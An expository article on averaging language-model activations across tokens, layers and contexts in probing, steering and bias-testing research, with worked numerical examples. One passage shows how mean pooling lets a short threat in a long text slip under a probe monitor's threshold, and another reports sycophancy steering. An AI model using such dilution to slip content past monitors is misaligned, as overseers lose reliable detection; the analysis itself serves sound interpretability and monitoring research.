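# Averaging over layers, tokens and contexts in the study of language model representations

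## What gets averaged when researchers study a model's representations?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while a rarer one is split into several pieces, or subwords. For example, "unhelpfulness" might become "un", "help", "ful" and "ness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of processing blocks called layers. Each layer updates every token's vector, drawing on the vectors of other tokens. Some models have 30 layers or fewer and others 80 or more (Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand, 2026, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*). In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The last token's vector is therefore the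 only one that can reflect the whole text, and many researchers use just that one.

The vector for one token after one layer is called an activation, or hidden state. It depends on the layer, the token and the surrounding text, or context, so it can be written as h(layer, token, context). For example, the word "bank" at layer 10 has one activation in a text about rivers and another in a text about mortgages. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers, when it reads a text of 100 tokens.

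Researchers usually want to know things like whether the model represents a statement as false or associates mathematics with men, rather than anything about one of those 3,200 vectors. To answer such questions from the activations, they have to discard most of the detail. They call this reduction pooling, and the most common way to do it is to take a mean.

### Four methods that rest on averages

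*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) defines a probe as a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while leaving the model unchanged. The simplest kind, a linear probe, uses a direction w, which is a vector with as many numbers as the activation h. Multiplying w and h number by number and adding the products gives a score, w · h, and a high score means that the property is probably present. Researchers often grade a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a random text with the property scores higher than a random text without it. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. A linear probe takes one vector at a time, but a text supplies hundreds, so researchers need a pooling rule to get a single score for the text.

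A difference-in-means direction needs no training. The researcher averages the activations of examples with the property, averages those of examples without it, and subtracts the second mean from the first. The result can serve as the weight vector w of a linear probe. The method ignores how widely the activations vary within each group, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) point out in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. The calculation often nests one average inside another. For example, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) builds a direction for altruism from pairs of altruistic and selfish responses by averaging the activations of all tokens in each response, subtracting the selfish average from the altruistic one in each pair, and averaging those differences over all pairs.

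A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) made such vectors from multiple-choice questions. They gave the model each question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the other answer. They took the difference between the activations at the two letters and averaged it over all the pairs, then added the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. When a user proposed living on dessert, the model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added and advised against it with the vector subtracted. Up to a scale factor, this vector is the difference in means again, so the same calculation can both detect a property and change it, though not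 necessarily equally well. Sadeghi and Becker found that in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the direction that steered best was either the plain difference in means or closer to it than the direction that detected best.

An embedding bias test measures whether a model's vectors for some words lie closer to one group of words than to another. The best known is the Word Embedding Association Test, which Caliskan and colleagues introduced in 2017. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) illustrates it with target words from mathematics ("algebra", "geometry") and the arts ("poetry", "symphony"), and two lists of attribute words, male and female. For each target word, the analyst subtracts its mean cosine with the female words from its mean cosine with the male words. (The cosine compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is 1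 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.) To get the effect size, the analyst subtracts the mean of these differences over the arts words from their mean over the mathematics words, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the differences over all the target words. A positive value indicates the expected stereotype and a negative one its reverse, as *The SAME score* (2022) explains. A value near zero is harder to interpret, because the test can confirm a bias but cannot prove that there is none, as *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) warns.

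### The choices along each axis

Researchers can average a model's representations over tokens, layers or contexts, and most methods involve a choice about each, whether or not it is stated.

| Method | Tokens | Layers | Contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Last token, mean, maximum or learned weights | Usually one chosen layer; sometimes learned weights over all layers | Fitted on many texts, then one score per text |
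| Difference-in-means direction | Last token, or mean over the response | One chosen layer | Mean within each group of examples |
| Steering vector | One position, such as the answer letter, or mean over the response | The single layer, or short run of layers, with the largest average effect | Mean over pairs of prompts |
| Embedding bias test | The vector of one word; a word in several pieces needs a rule of its own | One layer, or mean over all layers | Mean over the words in each list, often in one template or with no sentence at all |

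*Local Contrastive Editing of Gender Stereotypes* (2024) is an example of the bottom row. Its procedure feeds each word by itself to the model BERT, between a start marker and an end marker, then computes an effect size at every hidden layer and reports the mean over layers.

Choosing the best single layer still depends on an average. Panickssery and colleagues tested every layer and chose the one where steering had the largest average effect over 50 test questions, which was layer 13 in the smaller of their two models. A different average can lead to a different choice. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) selects one layer for detecting each behaviour and five consecutive layers for steering it. For sycophancy, detection worked best at layer 19 of 32 and steering at layers 6 to 10.

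Researchers decide which tokens are eligible before they apply any rule to them. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) pools over 128 tokens that the model generates and leaves out the prompt by default. Bajwa and Poesio removed the formatting tokens around each message because these made up 53% of the tokens in the training texts for one of their behaviours and were the same whether or not the behaviour was present.

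Few researchers test these choices. Agarwal (2026) notes in *PoolBench* that published steering work typically uses only one rule for selecting or averaging tokens, most often the last token or the mean. Agarwal compared 19 rules on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and toxicity, in three models. Averaged over the concepts, the last token reached an AUROC of 0.764, the mean 0.770 and the best rule, which pools over windows of tokens, 0.780. These averages understate how much the choice matters for some concepts, because they include concepts that are easy under almost any rule and others that no rule detects well. On the concepts in between, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The best rule also depends on the property being detected. Bajwa and Poesio detected sycophancy best from the last token and high-stakes situations best from a mean over all tokens.

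Researchers can learn the weights of an average from data. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, reduce a model's activations in two steps, first over the tokens within each layer and then over the layers. On a set of toxic and harmless prompts, a fixed rule at both steps scored 73.5 on F1, a measure out of 100 that balances missed cases against false alarms. Learned weights scored 80.5, and a larger attention network scored 84.5. Some of that gain may come from the extra trainable parameters (about 100,000 and 35 million, against some 3,000) rather than from a better choice of tokens and layers, although Meyoyan and Del Corro favour the second explanation.

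### The order of operations

Averaging activations and then scoring the average gives the same number as scoring each activation and then averaging the scores, provided that the probe is linear. For n tokens with activations h₁ to hₙ,

(w · h₁ + … + w · hₙ) / n = w · [(h₁ + … + hₙ) / n].

The order of scoring and averaging still doesn't matter if a constant is added to every score. Bajwa and Poesio score every token and then average the scores. This gives each text the same score as averaging the token representations first, and also provides a score for each token, which they can display as a heat map.

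With a non-linear probe, the two orders give different results. Suppose three tokens have linear scores of 0, 0 and 3, and the probe converts scores into probabilities with the logistic function. Averaging first gives a score of 1 and a probability of 0.73. Converting first gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0.95, with a mean of 0.65. An alarm set at 0.7 would go off only if the scores were averaged first. Published descriptions can blur the difference. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its baselines, a small neural network, as acting on the pooled vector, but its formula defines a different probe, which applies the network to each token and averages the outputs.

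"Max pooling" can refer to two different operations. Hazenoot and colleagues take the largest value in each dimension across the tokens, which produces a new vector, while Sadeghi and Becker score every token and keep the largest score. Suppose two tokens have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the score is the dot product with w = (1, 1). Each token scores 1, so the largest score is 1. The vector of largest values is (1, 1), which scores 2 and is not the activation of either token.

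The order also matters for cosines, because a vector's length affects a mean of vectors but not a cosine. Against the direction (1, 0), the vectors (3, 4) and (1, 0) have cosines of 0.6 and 1, which average 0.8. Their mean vector, (2, 2), has a cosine of only 0.71 because the longer vector contributes more to it. Signs can also cause problems. One of the methods that Hazenoot and colleagues test produces five directions per layer with arbitrary signs, so before averaging any cosines they flip each direction that correlates negatively with the labels.

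The choice of tokens can affect even a linear probe, because its direction, w, has to be estimated from data. Sadeghi and Becker separate estimating w from scoring with it. When they estimated w from last tokens but scored every token and kept the maximum, AUROC fell in all six of their tests, by 0.04 to 0.10. When they used the mean at both steps, AUROC stayed within 0.016 of the last-token figure. They conclude only that a direction fitted at the last token does not carry over to scoring every token. A direction estimated from every token separately might do better, but they did not test one.

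### A grid small enough to check by hand

Suppose an analyst has a linear probe for some property at each of two layers and runs both probes on two texts of three tokens each. A positive score indicates the property, and a negative score indicates its opposite.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context A, layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Context A, layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Context B, layer 1 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
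| Context B, layer 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The mean of all twelve scores is 0.17. An analyst with only that number would say that the model barely represents the property.

A second analyst, who reads only the last token and averages over the two contexts, gets 0 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2, and would conclude that the property first appears at layer 2. A third, who averages over layers and tokens within each context, gets 0.67 for A and −0.33 for B, and would naturally report that the property is present in A and weakly reversed in B. The arithmetic is correct in each case, but the strongest responses in the grid, the 3 and −3 at layer 1, cancel when averaged over contexts, so only the third analyst's results reflect them at all.

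We can't tell from the scores alone which report is closest to the truth, because that depends on whether the texts have the property. If A has the property and B has its opposite, layer 1 separates them by six points and layer 2 doesn't separate them at all, so "it first appears at layer 2" is backwards. If both texts have the property, layer 2 is the reliable layer and layer 1's score for B is wrong.

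The order of operations matters when a mean is combined with a maximum. For context B, averaging over layers first gives 0, 0 and −1, with a maximum of 0. Taking the maximum over tokens first gives 0 at layer 1 and 1 at layer 2, with a mean of 0.5. The grid also treats a 3 at layer 1 as equivalent to a 3 at layer 2, which isn't guaranteed when each layer has its own probe. Scales can also differ greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in a Llama model and of 4,000 to 7,000 in a Gemma model.

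### Why average at all

Researchers average partly to reduce noise. If each of n measurements has an independent error of typical size s, their mean has an error of about s/√n, so 400 pairs of prompts give a direction with a twentieth of the noise of a single pair. Panickssery and colleagues give this reason for preferring their method to an earlier one that used a single pair. Averaging matched pairs also removes what the two prompts in each pair share, such as the wording of the question. The noise calculation assumes that the signal is the same in every pair and only the errors vary.

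The other reasons are practical. A monitor has to compare one score with one threshold, and a results table has room for one figure per model. An ordinary classifier also needs vectors of the same size, whether the text is a 12-token sentence or a 4,000-token document. Averaging the token vectors produces one, and the result doesn't grow in magnitude with the length of the text, as a sum would.

Sometimes the mean is itself the quantity researchers want. Hazenoot and colleagues built ten-sentence paragraphs in which zero to ten sentences concerned a given topic, such as the environment, and checked whether a probe's score rose with that number. The rank correlation between the score and the number of on-topic sentences was between 0.82 and 0.93 with mean pooling, and between 0.61 and 0.89 with the rule that had been most accurate at classifying single sentences, which was usually to take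 the last token or the maximum.

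## When does a mean erase a signal, and when does it create one?

When a signal varies between pairs of prompts or between tokens, averaging reduces noise but can also shrink the signal, skew it towards a few atypical vectors, or produce a value unlike any of the data. Each of these effects has a simple formula, so an analyst can calculate beforehand how large it could be.

### Signals of opposite sign

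Suppose a property shifts some activations by v, a vector of length 1, and shifts the others by −v. If a share p of them move along v, the mean shift is

pv + (1 − p)(−v) = (2p − 1)v.

With p = 0.6 the vectors partly cancel, and their mean is 0.2v, a fifth as long as each of them. With p = 0.5 they cancel completely, and the mean is zero even though every activation moved by a full unit.

If 60% of examples move by a unit vector v and 40% move by −v, their mean is 0.2v. An analyst who rescales this mean to length 1 gets v back, and can't tell from the result that 40% of the examples moved the opposite way. The signal is also only a fifth as large as it would be if every example moved by v, while the noise is the same size. Because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of examples, the analyst needs at least 25 times as many examples to see the signal as clearly.

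One way to measure cancellation is to compare lengths before and after averaging:

R = (mean length of the vectors) / (length of their mean).

R is 1 when all the vectors point the same way. It is 5 in the example with p = 0.6, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0.5. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, makes this comparison on steering data by dividing the length of each activation difference by the length of the mean difference. Braun also computes the cosine between each difference and the mean. For vectors of length 1, these cosines average exactly 1/R. In the example, 60% of the cosines are 1 and 40% are −1, so their average is 0.2.

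An average cosine of 0.2 with v can arise because some examples point the opposite way from v, or because every vector leans slightly towards v and otherwise points in a direction of its own. A histogram of the cosines distinguishes the two cases, since the first has a cluster at −1 and the second has everything near 0.2. A short mean can also arise from examples that share nothing. If 100 vectors of length 1 are all at right angles to one another, their mean has a length of 1/√100, or 0.1.

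R also depends on how the analyst pairs positive examples with negative ones. Braun points out that the pairing doesn't affect the steering vector, which is one group's mean minus the other's. The pairing does change the individual differences, along with their lengths and cosines, so two values of R are comparable only if the analysts formed their pairs in the same way.

### A few strong tokens among many weak ones

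A signal can also disappear when nothing opposes it. Suppose a probe gives a score of s to k tokens in a text and a lower score of b to all the others. For a text of T tokens, the mean score is

[ks + (T − k)b] / T = b + (k/T)(s − b).

Averaging over tokens dilutes a short signal, and the dilution depends on the length of the text as much as on the strength of the signal. Suppose a document of 10,000 tokens contains a threat 20 tokens long. If the threatening tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the mean is −1 + 0.002 × 6 = −0.988, compared with −1 without the threat. If an alarm goes off above zero, the threat would have to run to 1,667 tokens to trigger it. In a message of 100 tokens, the original 20 would be enough, because the mean would be 0.2.

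An analyst could lower the threshold to detect the shift of 0.012, but only if other variation is small enough. If each token's score carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the mean over 10,000 tokens still has noise of 0.01, which is nearly as large as the shift. For token noise of σ, the shift divided by the noise in the mean is k(s − b)/(σ√T), so a threat of fixed length gets harder to find as the text around it grows. Documents also differ in their background score b, perhaps because of topic or style, and averaging over more tokens doesn't remove that difference. If b varies by 0.1 from one document to the next, a shift of 0.012 can't be distinguished from that variation.

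Taking the maximum avoids dilution but can create a signal from noise. The largest of 10,000 draws of normal noise is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean. If token noise has a standard deviation of 1, the maximum for a harmless document would be about 2.9, which is below 5. If the standard deviation is 2, the maximum would be about 6.7, which is higher than the value of a typical threatening token.

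### Weights that nobody chose

The mean of data that fall into groups is a weighted sum of the group means,

M = w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + …,

where each m is the mean of one group and each w is that group's share of the data. The shares often follow from how someone happened to collect the data. For example, suppose a text of 100 tokens has a mean score of 2 and a text of 900 tokens has a mean score of 0. Averaging the two text means gives 1. Pooling all 1,000 tokens gives 0.2, because the longer text now has nine times the weight.

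Unequal weights can reverse a comparison. If A and B are two models, or two layers, measured on the same groups, the gap between their overall means splits into two sums over the groups:

M(A) − M(B) = Σ w(A)[m(A) − m(B)] + Σ [w(A) − w(B)]m(B).

The first sum is positive whenever A leads in every group. The second depends on how the data for A and B are spread over the groups. If a larger share of A's data than of B's comes from low-scoring groups, the second sum is negative. It can then outweigh the first, which produces a Simpson reversal. In graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, for example, 44% of men and 35% of women got in, but an analysis that allowed for departments found a small bias in favour of women, who had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If A and B have the same weights, the second sum is zero and no reversal is possible.

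Longer vectors contribute more to a plain mean, and a single very long one can dominate it. Suppose 99 tokens have the activation (1, 0) and one has (0, 1000). Their mean is (0.99, 10), which has a cosine of only 0.10 with the direction that the 99 tokens share. Scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging gives a mean of (0.99, 0.01) and a cosine above 0.999.

Lengths this uneven do occur in language models. The vectors of certain tokens contain a few extremely large values, called "massive activations". *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in Llama 2 7B at two tokens, starting with the output of layer 2. Massive activations often exceed ordinary values by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). Their size depends on the model's design and training. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) followed a model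 through 56 training checkpoints and found that the largest value in any coordinate, averaged over layers, grew from 8.7 to 320. In a version with an extra gate in its attention mechanism, this average never exceeded 69.4.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in a single layer and then keep a stable direction. Because the direction is stable, they add nearly the same vector to the mean of every text. Suppose the ordinary tokens of two texts contribute (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to their means, and a massive token contributes (0, 10) to both. The means are (1, 10) and (−1, 10), with a cosine of 0.98, so averaging makes the texts look almost identical even though their ordinary tokens point in opposite directions.

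Subtracting one mean from the other removes the shared part and leaves (2, 0), so a difference-in-means direction can avoid the problem, but only if the massive token contributes equally to both groups. If one group's texts were half as long, the token would contribute (0, 20) to that group's mean, and the difference between the groups would mostly reflect text length. An analyst can prevent this by dropping the massive tokens or by scaling every vector to length 1 before averaging, though scaling discards any information carried by the vectors' lengths.

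### Averages of absolute values

The obvious remedy for cancellation is to ignore the signs. Effects of 2 and −2 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 2. The trouble is that measurement noise also has signs, and ignoring them prevents the noise from cancelling. If the true effect is zero and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the mean of the absolute measurements is

σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

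Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 components of a model, none of which has any effect, and each measurement has noise of 0.5. The average absolute effect will be about 0.4. Testing 10,000 components would only estimate the same 0.4 more precisely.

The analyst can't fix this by subtracting 0.8σ from every result, because the error shrinks as the true effect grows:

| True effect, in units of σ | Mean absolute measurement, in units of σ |
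|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 |

The correct amount to subtract depends on the size of the true effect, which the analyst is trying to find out. *Effects of partitioning and extrapolation on the connectivity of potential magnetic fields* (2008), a solar physics paper, makes this point about its own measurements and uses a correction that reduces the error but does not always remove it.

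The same floor inflates measures of unfairness. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) examines statistics that summarise how much a model's performance differs between groups of people. One such statistic is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between each group's score and the mean of all the groups. The paper proves that sampling noise makes the expected value of this statistic higher than its true value. For example, if a model is 80% accurate for every group and an auditor tests it on 25 people from each of many groups, the measured accuracies will differ from their mean by about 6 percentage points on average. Small groups are common in practice. In the Adult income data, a standard benchmark for such audits, many groups defined by race and ten-year age band contain only one person.

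Lum and colleagues recommend the variance instead, because its error has a simple form. The expected variance between the measured group scores equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of those scores. An auditor can estimate the sampling variance and subtract it. Anyone who calculates the uncertainty by resampling the data needs a second correction, because resampling adds its own noise. On the Adult data, the differences between groups were significant before correction but not after.

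Multiplying two independent measurements of each effect, for instance from two halves of the prompts, avoids both cancellation and the floor. *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity* (2020) explains the principle for distances between patterns of activity. Squaring a noisy measurement also squares the noise, which always gives a positive number, whereas the noise terms in a product of two independent measurements average to zero. True effects of 2 and −2 both give products that average 4, while a component with no effect gives products that average 0. The method fails if a single component has opposite effects on different prompts, because those effects have already cancelled within each half.

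Noise also raises the cancellation ratio R, because it increases the average length in the numerator but mostly cancels in the mean vector. Suppose every vector in a large sample contains the same signal of length 1 plus random noise of length 3 at right angles to it. The average length is √10, or about 3.2, and the mean vector has a length close to 1. R is then about 3.2, even though the signal is identical in every example.

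### Means that resemble no example

A mean can fall where there are no data. Suppose a model represents the seven days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Because of this even spacing, the mean of all seven is the centre of the circle, which is equally far from every day. The mean of two neighbouring days is 0.90 from the centre, still close to the circle, but the mean of two days that are three apart is only 0.22 from the centre.

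In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) showed that models represent days and months in circles. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once, and looked for clusters of similar directions. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found circles of days and of months in calendar order. They then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly. When the researchers replaced the position on the circle with that of another day and set everything else in the activation to its average over the prompts, the effect in early layers was almost as large as when they replaced the whole activation. They also moved the activation to points throughout the inside of the circle, and the results suggested that Mistral reads the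 day from the angle, which is undefined at the centre.

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) explain the circles in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*. They observe that how often two months occur together in text depends only on the interval between them, and prove that this symmetry produces a circle in word embedding models. It is less clear whether models calculate with the circles. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B finds the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. When they transplanted the relevant part of the activation into an ordinary addition prompt, the model tended to output 14. So that model arranges the months in a circle but doesn't use the circle to add them.

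Even so, leaving the circle affects what a model produces. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) averaged the activations for each answer, in this case a day of the week. They then moved the model's activations from one mean to another, either along a curve fitted through all the means or along a straight line, where every point is a weighted average of the two means. Probability passed from each day to the next in order along the curve. On the straight line it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the midpoint unrelated tokens were sometimes more probable than any day.

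The same problem arises on curves other than circles. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studied activations from which a model predicts numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, and found that they trace a curve as the distribution's mean changes. Adding a difference-in-means vector to activations for a mean of 300, in the direction of those for 700, moved the predictions' mean to 500 but made their spread too large. Averaging the two distributions themselves also widens the spread, so if both have a standard deviation of 100, their average has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 224. How much this matters depends on how curved the data are. *PersonaManifold* (2026) reports that straight lines between some pairs of persona representations crossed regions where no persona lies and produced incoherent behaviour, whereas for other pairs the straight and curved routes nearly coincided.

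Following the curve doesn't guarantee a meaningful result either. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the weekdays are seven separate states that happen to form a circle, with little that is meaningful between them. When they moved an activation round the circle at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, the output changed in steps, slowly near each day and quickly in between. The change was smooth only at a late layer, close to the output, where Wurgaft and colleagues had steered. Weekdays are discrete, so a continuous property such as colour might behave differently.

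Their test of uncertainty shows how a mean can suggest a state that the model rarely enters. They wrote prompts that divided the likelihood between two days, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." For days two or three apart, the activations for an even split formed two clusters, each in line with one of the days, rather than lying halfway along the arc between them. The mean of the two clusters does lie between the days, so an analyst who looked only at the mean would have concluded that the model represents doubt as a blend of the two. For days two apart, the activations also moved towards the centre as the prompt became more uncertain, from 0.56 of the circle's radius to 0.43, which an analyst who kept only the angles would have missed.

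### The right answer to a different question

In most of these cases the mean is the right statistic for some question. At Berkeley, 35% of female applicants were admitted, but that figure is poor evidence of how departments treated comparable applicants. A mean score of −0.988 is useless for detecting a 20-token threat, but an analyst needs a mean over tokens to estimate how much of a document concerns a topic.

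The centre of the circle can also be useful. Gupta and colleagues took web-page excerpts that ended in a day of the week, and found that activations for the same day were scattered by 0.65 of the circle's radius. They then made seven versions of each excerpt, one for each day, and subtracted the mean of the seven, which reduced the scatter to 0.23. Because that mean doesn't correspond to any day, it isolates what the rest of the excerpt contributes.

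Averaging absolute values introduces a different kind of error, because noise keeps the average above zero even when there is no effect. If 1,000 components have no effect and the absolute values of their measured effects average 0.4, that 0.4 reflects noise in the experiment, not a property of the model.

An average effect over a population is the hardest case to judge, because it is often what someone needs. Suppose an intervention raises a score by 1 on 70% of inputs and lowers it by 1 on the other 30%. The average effect is 0.4. A company that will apply the intervention to every input, and cares only about the total, needs only this number. The average is a poor guide if one bad response does more harm than one good response can make up for. It also doesn't describe the effect on any particular input, since no input changes by 0.4. And it holds only for the same mix of inputs. If the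 share that responds well drops to 40%, the average effect becomes −0.2, although neither the model nor the intervention has changed.

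## Does averaging over layers show where a model does its work?

Researchers who want to know where a model carries out a step, such as working out the grammar of a sentence, often report a single layer number, which is a mean over layers. Like an average effect, this mean depends on which sentences they tested, and a different selection can reverse the apparent order of two steps.

### The expected layer

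Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, introduced a number of this kind called the expected layer. They studied BERT, an early model that reads a whole sentence at once instead of from left to right, on eight labelling tasks. For each task they trained a series of probes. The first could use only layer 0, the word vectors that enter the model. The next could use layers 0 and 1, the one after that layers 0 to 2, and so on up to the top layer, L. If S(l) is the score of the probe that can use layers 0 to l, then layer l adds a gain of Δ(l) = S(l) − S(l − 1), and

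expected layer = [1·Δ(1) + 2·Δ(2) + … + L·Δ(L)] / [Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(L)].

Suppose a three-layer model scores 60 at layer 0, then 70, 85 and 90. The gains are 10, 15 and 5, so the expected layer is (10 + 30 + 15) / 30, or about 1.8.

Across BERT's layers, word classes such as noun and verb came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software ran these steps in roughly this order, so Tenney and colleagues concluded that BERT had rediscovered the classical pipeline. They added that the order holds on average but not for every sentence. In a sentence that began "he smoked Toronto in the playoffs", their probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto a place. The label changed to an organisation, the sports team, only after the probes had identified Toronto's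 role in the sentence.

The formula ignores layer 0, where the probes already got 89% of word classes right, so the expected layer for that task describes only the harder cases. The expected layer can also be one where the score doesn't improve. If a task gains 15 points at layer 1, 15 at layer 11 and none elsewhere, its expected layer is 6. Gains can also be negative, because an extra layer sometimes makes a probe overfit, as Tenney and colleagues saw in the last one or two layers. A task that gains 10 points at layer 2 and loses 2 at layer 12 has an expected layer of −0.5.

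### How the mix of examples can reverse the order

In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) repeated the experiment with seven of the tasks on a 12-layer BERT. They confirmed the earlier measurements but disputed the interpretation. They suspected that the order partly reflected context length, meaning the number of tokens an example spans, such as the length of a name or the distance between two grammatically linked words. As they allowed longer examples into the test set, the expected layer rose for four of the tasks, including coreference and grammatical links.

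They then sorted the test examples into bins of 0–2, 3–5, 6–8 and 9 or more tokens, and calculated an expected layer for each bin. Dependency parsing, which finds the grammatical links between words, had a lower expected layer than named-entity recognition, which labels names of people, places and organisations, in every bin. But dependency parsing had the higher expected layer in the same model if all its examples came from the longest bin and all the entity examples came from the 3–5 bin.

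This is a Simpson reversal. Here is one with invented numbers:

| | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 2 | 6 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Task B | 3 | 8 | 20% | 4.0 |

Task A comes at an earlier layer than the other task for both short and long examples, but its overall average is 1.2 layers later because most of its examples are long, and long examples come later. If both tasks had A's mix of lengths, A would come 1.8 layers earlier. The difference between their mixes moves A's average 3.0 layers later relative to the other task's, which produces the misleading 1.2-layer gap.

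The remedy that Slobodkin and colleagues propose is to impose one length distribution on both tasks. The analyst subtracts one task's expected layer from the other's within each bin, then averages these differences using a single set of weights:

adjusted difference = Σ P(bin) × [E(B, bin) − E(A, bin)].

B comes 1.8 layers later than A with A's lengths (7.0 against 5.2) and 1.2 layers later with B's lengths (4.0 against 2.8). The order is now right with either set of lengths, but the size of the gap depends on which set is used. If A came earlier than B for short examples and later for long ones, the order could depend on that choice too. Slobodkin and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting every bin separately.

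Even when the two tasks' test sets have matching lengths, their overall expected layers can weight the length bins differently. If the score is plain accuracy, each bin's weight is its share of the examples multiplied by the total gain in that bin, and that gain can differ between tasks. Calculating the difference between the tasks within each bin and then averaging those differences avoids this because both tasks get the same weights.

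The adjustment made a large difference to the results on real data. For one pair of tasks, the gap changed by 1.24 layers, making it more than 50 times as large. For another, it shrank by 0.73 layers, or 86%. Some pairs swapped order. By choosing a length distribution for each task separately, Slobodkin and colleagues could obtain 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

The 196 possible rankings are a lot for one model, but they are fewer than 4% of the 5,040 ways to order seven tasks. Many of them also arise only with length distributions that no ordinary dataset would have. Length is also part of the difference between the tasks, since coreference often links distant words and names are usually short. The unadjusted figure is a fair measure of how many layers a typical example needs, but it is poor evidence that BERT handles grammar before meaning.

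### The pipeline in later work

Researchers still disagree about the pipeline. Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, re-examined the BERT results and found no conclusive support for a separation by layer. Their probe, which also took account of token positions, training rounds and random seeds, revealed stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth. But *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) describes the pipeline as an emerging consensus and partly confirms it with a different, geometric method.

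*Derivational Probing* (2025) still uses the expected layer, applying it to parts of a sentence's grammar. It finds that BERT represents links inside a phrase at lower layers than links between the main verb and its subject or object. The study doesn't match the links by length. In one of its example sentences, "The concert caused a major stir", the verb is three words from "stir", while no link inside either noun phrase covers more than two. Length can't fully explain the difference, though, because in GPT-2 the two kinds of link had nearly equal expected layers.

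The same study examines whether timing matters for behaviour, using sentences such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes", where the verb has to agree with the more distant noun. The smaller BERT tended to fail when the links to the verb appeared too early, and the larger one when they appeared too late. Each model got more than 980 of 1,000 sentences right, so these averages cover fewer than 20 failures per model.

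A property may also be readable at every layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed each layer of 25 models separately, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B. In English, linear probes could identify a word's grammatical form, such as plural or past tense, with about 0.9 accuracy or more at every layer. Accuracy for the word's base form ("walk" for "walked") started between 0.8 and 1.0 and fell with depth. Tenney and colleagues' method can't show such a fall, because each of their probes has access to all the lower layers.

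The fall also varied widely across languages. In Turkish, accuracy for word identity dropped from 0.95 to 0.25, while in Russian and Chinese it was still between 0.6 and 0.8 in the later layers. Much of the high accuracy in early layers could come from the probes memorising words, so it doesn't prove that the model represents word identity there. When Li and Subramani gave each word a random label, their probes learned those labels almost as well.

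### Averages hidden inside a layer profile

Plotting a score for every layer avoids reducing the layers to one number, but each point is usually still an average over tokens, words or parts of the layer.

Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told Llama-3.1-8B not to mention a concept and used probes to check whether its activations still revealed the concept. They kept only the cases where the model obeyed, and measured how much higher the probe's output probability was than on prompts that didn't involve the concept. With the last token's activations, the increase peaked at 0.28 at layer 3 and faded in deeper layers. With activations averaged over all tokens, it reached 0.63 at layer 1 and stayed high through nearly all the layers.

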